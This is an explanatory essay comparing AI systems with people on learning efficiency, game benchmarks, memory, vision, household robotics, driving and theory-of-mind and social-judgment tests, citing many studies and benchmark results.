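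People were still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. The foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per attempt, plus the $5 bonus, which comes to about $35 per finished game at the success rate on the public set.

The foundation's annual contest is a better test of learning on a small budget, because entries have to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in December 2026, and that four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize. The best entry on the games, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.6 percent, and the $700,000 grand prize for the games is still unclaimed.

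### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, a technique it calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

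The foundation had two reasons for keeping the test setup simple. In its early trials, researchers built harnesses after studying three of the public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another, so much of the skill evidently came from the people who designed the harness. The foundation also thinks that a future AGI should manage with the standard interface.

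A harness can also be designed for these games in general without containing the answer to any particular one. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions and use it to plan. Their 99 percent is hard to compare with the human results because they reran any game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better score, while people had one attempt.

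OpenAI's memory settings are different, since they come from its ordinary products and contain no advice about games. They seem fairer than the standard harness for a comparison with people, because human players don't have to forget their reasoning after every move. The standard score is still useful for comparing companies, and it shows how well a model can choose what to write down for itself.

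Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, although the first score came from OpenAI's harness and the second from the standard one. Under the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7, which is still a very large improvement for two months. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so keeping a good record mattered more in these games than the reasoning setting.

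### Why passing the test isn't AGI

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It doesn't claim that Astra qualifies. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and they fit on a small grid. Real projects are messier, and often nobody has defined success. The foundation says it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which should test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

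A system that can't learn a simple game lacks something people have, but learning one may not be enough for AGI, because the system could still lack other things. The foundation could still appear to be changing its standard after a machine has met it, since it published its human results in support of the statement "We do not yet have AGI." Its position would be more convincing if it said which future result would change its mind.

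Gary Marcus (2026) responded to Astra on the day of its release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic descriptions of the games, an approach he had long recommended. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that outsiders knew little about how the system worked.

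His prediction has held up fairly well so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants. This is one reviewer's judgment, but Epoch AI's tests on its own office work suggest the same. A game player also has to discover the goal, but the game confirms it when a level ends, while a colleague's half-stated request comes with no such confirmation.

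By Chollet's own definition, the games are also an incomplete measure, because the scoring counts the actions a model takes in a new game but not the practice it had beforehand. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has trained its model on thousands of similar games, and even a model without that training has read more than any person could.

### A child's words and a model's text

Alex Warstadt, Aaron Mueller and colleagues, who launched the BabyLM Challenge in 2023, estimated that children take in fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on some 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many. A child hearing words at the same rate would need 1.4 million years to hear them all. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimated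 that these models receive between 10,000 and 100,000 times as much language as children do.

A model also learns far more facts and languages than a child does, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency. BabyLM, a contest for models trained on at most 100 million words, addresses this by testing mainly grammar and basic language understanding. In the first contest, the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, so a machine doesn't need that much text to learn grammar. However, entrants could train on the same text as often as they liked, while a child can't replay a year of conversation hundreds of times. In the second contest, scores also rose strongly with the amount of computing used.

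In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about 1,000 puzzles and no ordinary text. The model solved 44 percent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. People do better without practice puzzles, but they already have years of experience with objects and shapes.

The main objection to counting words is that it leaves out that experience. Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which two million nerve fibers have each carried roughly a byte per second from the eyes to the brain. The total is about 10¹⁴ bytes, at least as much as the text in a large training set. But most of this visual data is repetitive, and blind children still learn to talk. Adding images to training data hasn't easily improved language models either. In the second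 BabyLM contest, no entry in the track that combined text with images beat the organizers' baseline models.

Evolution also gives children a head start by passing on a good way of learning and some expectations about what there is to learn. The genome is too small to hold a library of text. It has about three billion letters with four possible values each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, while 15 trillion tokens of text take up tens of terabytes. Chollet's definition would count what evolution passes on as part of what the child started with, but nobody knows how to measure it, so nobody can say exactly how much more efficient children are. Still, the head start seems unlikely to account for the whole factor of 10,000 or more, and Frank lists the social, interactive way in which children hear language as another possible explanation.

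Models learn much faster after training than during it. Astra needed only a few moves to learn how a new game worked, and a user can teach a model an invented word with one example. But this learning takes place in the model's context window and usually doesn't last.

### Why a model doesn't keep what it learns

Everything a language model retains from training is in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its answers. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, and every user gets the same ones. A model that learns a game in one conversation will have to learn it again in the next unless some record of the game is added to its context.

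Updating the weights to learn something new can damage what a network has already learned. For example, a tiny network might have two weights, w₁ and w₂, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If both weights are 1, it correctly outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. If it is then trained to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0, only w₁ affects the output, so training raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for the old one. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 would satisfy both, and training on the two examples together would find those values.

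Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed the same effect in 1989. They taught a network to add 1 to other digits, then taught it to add 2, and it quickly forgot how to add 1. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Children don't forget how to add 1 when they start learning to add 2. Mixing old examples with new ones largely prevents the problem, but the network then has to be retrained on old material whenever it learns something new.

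Companies also have practical reasons not to let a model learn from every conversation. They test a model before releasing it, and the results would no longer apply if the model kept changing. They would also have to keep one customer's secrets out of another's answers and stop users from teaching the model bad habits. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after users prompted it to post racist messages.

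Developers therefore let models keep notes instead. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without changing any weights in response to the test games. As each agent plays, it saves to files the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out, and scripts it may reuse. When its context fills up, it continues from those files. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's best-paper prize with a related idea, keeping a complete record of a game and letting the model search it with code.

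For a game that lasts a few minutes, this works well enough to beat most people. There is less evidence about longer periods. In 2024, Adyasha Maharana and colleagues tested models on records of conversations spread over as many as 35 sessions, and the models scored less than half as high as people. But those conversations averaged only about 9,000 tokens, which current models can read all at once, so the test is now a weak measure of lasting memory. GPT-5's scores of zero for storing memories on the Hendrycks scale are also out of date.

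Even good notes may not replace what people gain from experience. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, practiced tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having done it before. A model with a notebook is in nearly the opposite position, since it can read what happened yesterday but hasn't become more skilled. It can make up for this when a skill can be written as a program, as Astra did with its maze. Judgment is harder to save in a file. A new designer who put too much into a graphic, as Fable 5.1 did in Epoch AI's test, would probably need to hear that criticism only a few times. The model can also follow the criticism, but somebody has to put it back into the context for every new graphic.

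## Seeing, moving and handling the physical world

Physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, are even harder to record in a file than a designer's judgment. If Moravec's paradox still holds, machines should be weakest at seeing and handling things. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reports that the best model misreads about half of all analog clocks and that robots fail at 88 percent of household tasks. These figures seem to support the paradox, but the household figure is now badly out of date, and the clock figure probably is too.

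### Telling the time

The clock score comes from ClockBench, a 2025 test with 180 clock designs and 720 questions. In a typical question, the test-taker sees a picture of a clock and has to say what time it shows. In March 2026 the leading model, GPT-5.4, got 50.1 percent right according to the report's highlights, or 50.6 percent according to its main text. People scored 90.1 percent. Among wrong answers, the median error was three minutes for people and between one and three hours for the models.

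The size of an error in reading a clock is a clue to its cause. An hour hand moves 30 degrees an hour and a minute hand 6 degrees a minute, so at 3:40 they stand at 110 and 240 degrees from the top. Misjudging the minute hand by 18 degrees gives an error of three minutes, while mixing up the hands gives a reading of about 8:18. A careful reader would catch the second mistake, because at 8:18 the hour hand should be at 249 degrees, not 240. Errors of an hour or more suggest that models often pick the wrong hour or the wrong hand, and don't check whether the positions of the two hands are consistent.

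One explanation for models' errors in reading clocks is a lack of varied examples. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, probably because advertisers often photograph clocks set to that time. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, tested whether further training would help GPT-4.1. According to Stanford HAI's summary, training on 5,000 artificial clock images improved results on familiar styles but not on distorted dials or thinner hands. When the model confused the hands, it also became worse at judging their direction, which suggests that it has trouble combining several visual cues.

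The way models take in images may add to this. They commonly cut a picture into squares and turn each square into a token. The robot model in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) turns a 224 by 224 pixel picture into 256 tokens, so each token covers 14 by 14 pixels. A clock hand crosses several squares, and the model has to piece its length together from them. That could make two hands easy to confuse, though for clocks this is still a guess.

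Models were already improving quickly. In early 2025, the best of the seven models in *Lost in Time* (2025) read 22.6 percent of a different set of clocks correctly. By November 2026, *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) was using GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, alongside a specialized program, to judge whether computer-generated clocks were readable. This doesn't measure the models' accuracy, but they would be of little use as judges if they misread half the clocks.

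### Household chores in a simulator

The main text of the AI Index reports a winning score of 12.4 percent in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics contest held entirely in simulated houses. The report's highlights describe this result as robots succeeding in only 12 percent of "real household tasks", although no robot was tested in a real home. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples of these tasks, and Margondai and colleagues repeat the claim.

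The simulated robot has wheels and two arms. Its 50 tasks included switching on a radio and much longer chores. The winning system met about 26 percent of the goals, counting partial success.

There is no measured human score to compare with the 12.4 percent. Margondai and colleagues put people at 100 percent because people do such things routinely. People operated the simulated robot by remote control to record 200 demonstrations of each task, which took between six and seven minutes on average, so the robot's body can do the tasks. A proper human baseline would be how often such operators succeed on their first try within the robot's time limit. It would probably be below 100 percent, because controlling a robot's arms remotely is much clumsier than using your own.

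The 2026 contest doubled the number of tasks to 100 and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. He, Ye and colleagues came second, completing 41.2 percent of the private test (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026). *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 45.4 percent on the public version. The best-known figure for household robots therefore more than tripled in a year.

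Easier new tasks can't be the whole reason. Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025, came ninth in 2026 even though the share of goals their robot met on the 50 tasks that appeared in both years rose from 26 to 37 percent.

### Familiar and unfamiliar settings

Robots are far more reliable at tasks they have practiced. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the system that won a contest of simulated tasks known in advance. It succeeded 99.3 percent of the time from 1,000 new starting positions per task. Entrants in the BEHAVIOR Challenge also train on demonstrations of the chores in the test, so even the 41 percent figure does not measure success on new chores.

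Success rates with real robots are lower than the best rates in simulation. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports tests on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 attempts at each. Its system succeeded 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent for π0.5, a widely used robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. Putting something away on a table is also still much easier for robots than tidying an unfamiliar kitchen.

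In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language-model agents could control simulated robots under different conditions. The tasks included untying a knot and putting a tomato in a closed fridge. Under "privileged" conditions, an agent had access to the exact state of the simulated world and could restart without limit. Under "standard" conditions, it had only the robot's sensors and usually one attempt. On the same 391 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 77 percent under privileged conditions and 30 percent under standard ones.

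Even the standard conditions helped the agent, because the world paused while it was thinking. On 54 tasks that the team also ran without pauses, Astra's successes fell from 23 to 17. An unfamiliar home combines all these difficulties, since nobody tells the robot where things are, it can't undo mistakes such as breaking a glass, and pets keep moving while it thinks.

### A language model with two arms

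In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra choose every movement of a simulated two-armed robot, without extra training for the job. It succeeded in 22.5 percent of 2,100 attempts at 42 tasks, a higher rate than any of the 40 publicly listed robot models. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 percent with the same controls.

Astra's strengths and weaknesses look very much like Moravec's paradox inside a single machine:

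| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0% | 58.7% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Match an opponent's game tile | 0% | 90% |

In the tile game, Astra could pick out the right tile but never completed the task. While building a tower, it knocked over the blocks it had already stacked. Astra had an advantage over the robot models because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

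Practice helps a model even when it doesn't change the model's weights. Larchenko and colleagues let Astra rehearse household tasks in the simulator, where it could save a scene, retry the hard part and write notes. On 14 tasks it then averaged 0.64 out of 1, counting partial success, compared with 0.11 for their trained robot model. They had picked tasks on which the robot model was weak, so the comparison favors Astra. Still, in the last two days of practice, Astra succeeded on 8 of its 17 first attempts in rooms with a new layout, using only its notes. It was about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars per attempt.

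It is more practical for a language model to supervise while a robot model does most of the moving. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot model π0.5 supplied 85.6 percent of the movement steps, and Astra generated or corrected the rest. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports that an agent system built around trained robot models completed 37 percent of attempts at five chores from the BEHAVIOR benchmark, compared with 7 percent for π0.5 alone.

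### Driving

Driving is the physical skill with the best evidence that machines can beat people. By late 2025, Waymo had about 2,500 driverless taxis making some 450,000 trips a week in American cities, according to Stanford HAI. The report compares their crashes through September 2025 with an estimate for average human drivers driving the same distance in the same areas. Its categories add up to 94 crashes with a reported injury for Waymo, 81 percent fewer than the 501 estimated for human drivers.

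Waymo's advantage over human drivers was greatest at intersections, with 8 injury crashes against 198. There were 4 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 51. The advantage was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 44 against 76, and these made up almost half of Waymo's total. The counts don't show which car was at fault.

Waymo published these figures itself. Its cars work in areas with mostly good weather, and people can step in remotely when necessary. The average human driver is a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The data support the claim that Waymo's service is safer than typical driving where it operates, but they don't show how its cars would perform on a snowy mountain road.

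Driving requires fast perception and movement, so Moravec's paradox can't be right about physical skills in general. Driving differs from housework in that it involves little contact with objects. A driver controls little more than speed and direction and tries not to hit anything. The robot in the BEHAVIOR Challenge must control 23 separate values at every step, and nearly everything it does involves touching objects that slip, tip over or get stuck. The paradox still describes that kind of work fairly well.

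### Scarce data or the lack of a body

Stanford HAI considers data the biggest constraint on robots. Developers can collect text from the internet, but every example of a robot's movements requires a real robot or a detailed simulation. The 2026 BEHAVIOR demonstrations total about 1,950 hours, roughly an eighth of the time a four-year-old has spent awake.

The demonstrations also leave out much of what a child learns from. Larchenko and colleagues note that many attempts end after a single failed grasp, and that the demonstrations contain almost no recoveries. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a real robot made filter coffee, and simply retrying after a failure worked 14 percent of the time at one step and 8 percent at another. A small add-on that used the record of what had just happened raised these rates to 94 and 82 percent. Such large gains from a small addition are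 hard to explain if the robot had been failing because it lacked some deep understanding that only a living body could provide.

The rival explanation, which goes back to Dreyfus, is that a system must live and act in the physical world to understand it. Astra's failures fit this explanation quite well. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra lift objects to the wrong height or approach them at the wrong angle even when it seemed to have identified the task. They concede that poor visual perception or awkward controls could have caused the same errors.

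Wang and colleagues found that, at steps that needed precision, telling Astra exactly where everything was did not help by itself, but letting it start again did. This counts against poor vision as the main cause. Astra apparently needed to try the movement and see what happened. The result fits both explanations, because trying things is a way of collecting data as well as part of having a body.

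To separate the effects of seeing from those of controlling one's own movement, researchers could borrow a design from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They paired kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a small carriage that moved with the first. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kittens learned to guide their movements normally by sight.

In a version for machines, one copy of a model would control a robot for thousands of hours, while another would train on the complete recordings, including the commands and the touch sensor readings. Researchers would then have both copies handle unfamiliar objects and answer written questions, such as which of several wet glasses is likely to slip. If scarce data is the problem, the copy trained only on recordings should do about as well as the other, and both should keep improving with more hours of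 data. If understanding requires a body, the copy that controlled the robot should also be clearly better at the written questions. If it were better only at handling the objects, the result would show that acting is good practice for movement, but not that understanding depends on acting.

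## Understanding what other people think and feel

Language models were passing psychologists' tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or feel, well before robots could do much housework. Yet if Moravec's evolutionary explanation is right, understanding people should be about as hard for machines as tidying a kitchen, because both skills are ancient. Researchers disagree about whether the models understand people or have only learned to pass the tests.

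### The cat in the basket

The best-known test is the false-belief task. In a version that the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave to language models, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The model has to predict where John will look for the cat when he comes home.

John will look for the cat in the basket. To answer correctly, you have to keep track of both where the cat is and where John last saw it, and update only the cat's location when Mark moves it to the box. Children younger than about four usually say John will look in the box. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98 percent, and GPT-4 later solved 75 percent of a larger set of such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

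Kosinski thought this left two options: either the models have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, disagree that these are the only options. They use the mirror test as an analogy. A child who sees a red dot on her reflection and touches her forehead shows that she recognizes herself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but the test would still be a good one for children.

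### Five tests and 1,907 people

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough of the early comparisons. In 2023 the team gave five tests to people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. Follow-up experiments brought the total number of people to 1,907. For the four tests that were already public, the team also wrote new stories so that models couldn't just repeat answers from their training data.

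| Test | What the reader has to work out | GPT-4 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Where someone will look for an object that has moved | Equal, both near perfect |
| Irony | Whether a remark means the opposite of what it says | Better |
| Hinting | What someone wants when they only hint at it | Better |
| Strange stories | Why a character lies, jokes or bluffs | Better |
| Faux pas | Whether someone gave offense without knowing it | Worse |

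In one faux pas story, Lisa tells Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible and that she should get new ones, but Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually replied that the story didn't say. That is strictly true, but the official answer is no. When asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right, so it could make the inference even though its first score suggested it couldn't.

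Llama 2, the weakest model on most of the other tests, scored higher than people on this test. The answer scored as correct was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always gives that answer gets full marks. Strachan and colleagues then wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know. GPT-4 changed its answers to match, while Llama 2 answered much as it did when the story gave no clue either way. The original test had therefore been wrong to rank Llama 2 above GPT-4.

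### A bag you can see through

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to stories from tests that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 predicted this correctly. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a probability of 95 percent that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. The probability was 98 percent in a version where Sam couldn't read, and 87 percent in one where she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a story about a cat, GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99 percent that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it to the box himself.

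Ullman argues that one such failure can outweigh many successes, because it suggests that the model has no general method and is like a program that has only memorized a list of sums.

This argument depends on people passing the altered stories, but the 757 people whom Strachan and colleagues tested failed on half of the alterations. Perhaps they skimmed a familiar kind of story and expected the usual twist. If so, a model's failure may also be due to inattention rather than a missing ability, although it is hard to explain the mistake about Mark this way.

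Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story one step at a time to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. This inference depends on knowing that people learn things by seeing them, which is a basic part of theory of mind.

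### Do newer models still fail?

Newer models fail much less often. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models on new stories based on seven of Ullman's eight alterations, because models may have trained on the originals. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model passed most of them. They scored zero on two alterations, the one with see-through containers and the one that puts the object *on* something instead of *in* it, except that GPT-5 earned half marks for the see-through containers.

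In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. When Adu returns, he can see where the flower is by looking around the room. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. A human score on the same stories would help, given how people did on the earlier ones. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better than the models tested.

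GPT-5 can be less biased than people when judging what others believe. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom showed in 2007 that, in false-belief tasks, adults let what they know affect their judgment of what somebody else believes. Psychologists call this the "curse of knowledge." An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no sign of it in GPT-5, which assigned a probability of nearly 100 percent to the place where the character should expect the object to be. GPT-4o, an older model, made frequent mistakes.

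Researchers can also look inside a model to find out whether it works out the answer or recites it. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this mainly with Qwen2.5, a fairly small model from Alibaba. They found one group of components that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group that retrieves the answer. Much of this machinery seems to be general. The team also used tasks without any ordinary language and stories about outdated photographs, since a photograph of the cat in the basket, like a belief, becomes out of date when Mark moves the cat.

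This counts against the idea that the model has only memorized the story. It doesn't show that the model has a special faculty for understanding minds, though Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that some of its mechanisms are specific to beliefs. People may differ from the model in this respect, since in 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported a brain region that responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs.

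### Emotional intelligence by multiple choice

Answers about feelings are harder to score than answers about beliefs, because there is no physical fact to check them against. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five published tests. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for participants in the tests' earlier validation studies, many of whom were students.

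| What the test covers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best way to handle an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| Naming the emotion that a situation causes | 78% | 60% |
| Naming a blend of two emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Regulating your own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing a colleague's emotions | 75% | 45% |

In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answers come from experts or theories of emotion, so a high score shows that a model's answers match theirs for short, clear descriptions. This knowledge could help someone who wants advice about a difficult colleague.

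The two workplace tests, where the models' lead was largest, are also the hardest to interpret. People taking them have to say what they themselves would think or do. Someone who admits that they would brood over a boss's criticism loses marks, even if they know that brooding doesn't help. A model has no such habits to report, so its answer shows only which response it has learned to recommend.

The models could have seen these tests in training, since several are available online. But GPT-4 could also write new ones. The 467 people who took both versions averaged 62 percent on the originals and 63 percent on GPT-4's. Other participants judged 88 percent of the new scenarios to be clearly different from every original, so the model wasn't just repeating old questions. Schlegel and colleagues caution that real emotional situations are often ambiguous, and that the tests come from Australia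 and Switzerland and may not suit other cultures.

### Judging as people do

Many social questions, such as how much blame a careless driver deserves, have no official answer. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whether models give the same answers as people. They collected 258 experiments from 100 published papers, with material in text, images or video, and ran them on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. An AI agent converted each experiment into a file in a common format, and researchers checked it against the original. The web page for human participants and the prompt for the models both came from this file.

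Their main measure is R², the square of the correlation between people's average answers and a model's. Suppose people and two models read four stories and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that a character knew a secret:

| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | |
| Model A | 40 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 1.00 |

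The people's ratings and Model A's both average 50. The people's ratings differ from 50 by −30, −10, 10 and 30, and Model A's by −10, −30, 10 and 30. Multiplying each of the people's differences by Model A's matching difference and adding the results gives 300 + 300 + 100 + 900 = 1,600. The squares of the differences add up to 2,000 for each set of ratings, so the correlation is 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.8, and R² is 0.64.

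Model B gets a perfect score even though its first rating is 40 points too high, because R² depends only on whether the ratings rise and fall together. A model that rated the stories in exactly the reverse order would also score 1, because squaring removes the minus sign. Wu and colleagues also compared the full spread of answers, which would reveal both mistakes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best R² on text (0.59), images (0.58) and video (0.43). The human reference is how well two random halves of the participants agreed, measured over repeated splits and adjusted for sample size. It was 0.93 on text, 0.95 on images and 0.92 on video. These human figures come only from experiments with enough individual data. On the video experiments that met that standard, Gemini's R² was 0.23 rather than 0.43, so the video comparison is even worse for the models than the overall scores show.

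Models' fit to people has improved more slowly than their scores in mathematics and coding, where they approached full marks on several standard tests over the same two years. Fit is measured in R² and test scores in the percentage of correct answers, so the rates of improvement are only roughly comparable. On text, GPT-4o from 2024 scored 0.52 and the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.51, although GPT-5.2 was clearly better on images. Among openly available models, larger ones fit people better, but newer ones of the same size did so only on video. Wu and colleagues suggest that training suits subjects in which a computer can mark the answers, which is also the leading explanation for the uneven results in technical work.

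Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues trained on millions of human choices, scored 0.42 on text, lower than the 0.48 scored by an ordinary version of the Llama model it came from. Skill at predicting choices in one collection of experiments apparently doesn't carry over well to another.

### Worse answers and different answers

Wu and colleagues sorted the experiments into theory of mind, causal reasoning, moral judgment, language and physical reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers fit people's least well on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. This pattern differs from what Moravec's paradox would suggest for social skills. However, the fit depended more on the details of each experiment than on its topic. In 15 experiments that the team repeated with new participants, Gemini's R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.95.

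A low fit can mean that a model's answer is worse than people's, or only that it is different. In one experiment, a cloth covers an object, and the viewer has to say which of two objects is underneath. Of 29 people, 97 percent correctly picked the bicycle, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 picked the table every time. In another, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51. People suspected that he meant something like $500 or $1,000 and put only 19 percent on $51. Gemini put 100 percent on it, which is an odd way to interpret a friend's remark but not exactly a mistake.

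A theory-of-mind experiment shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model has misread a scene or misjudged what the people in it know. Pirates land on an island and walk straight to the spot where they dig, passing close to a map without picking it up. People concluded that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, rating this 82 out of 100 on average. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 averaged 36. At least once, GPT-5.2 explained that the pirates had made a detour to get the map. If they had, its low rating would be sensible, so it may have misread the picture rather than reasoned poorly about what the pirates knew.

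Better reasoning does not seem to explain why models fit people badly, at least in the 11 experiments with published accuracy scores. In those, people averaged 79 percent and Gemini 73 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini also tended to fit people better where it was more accurate relative to them. These results are of little use for judging the other 247 experiments, many of which have no correct answer.

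Poor data explains at most part of the gap. In the 15 repeated experiments, the new participants' averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. Gemini did slightly better than the new participants in three of the 15.

Whether a difference between a model and people matters depends on what the model is used for. A company that tests a product on a model instead of customers needs the model to answer as customers would, including their mistakes. The answers also need to vary as people's do, but when Wu and colleagues asked Claude Opus the same question repeatedly, its answers varied only about a tenth as much as people's. A model that assists a doctor doesn't need to share a patient's misconceptions, as long as it can recognize them.

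### Understanding in use

A model can work out what someone believes but fail to use that when predicting what they will do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives the example of Mary, who picks up a can of moldy chips in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models correctly answer that Mary doesn't know the chips are moldy, but often predict that she will report the mold instead of paying.

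Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this kind of use directly by turning the false-belief task around. The model is told what a character should end up believing, and has to bring it about by moving people and objects. To make Sally believe that a sandwich is in the fridge when it isn't, for example, you could let her see it there, send her out and then move it. The team also asked each model ordinary questions about matching stories. These are the results for tasks that involved a false belief:

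| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5's large lead was not apparent from the questions alone. Forty people who used a click-and-drag version did better than all the models except GPT-5, though their lead over Sonnet 4.5 was too small to be conclusive. Moving the same problem from a hospital to a wedding reception changed people's success rate less than GPT-5's, which may mean that GPT-5 relies more on the wording.

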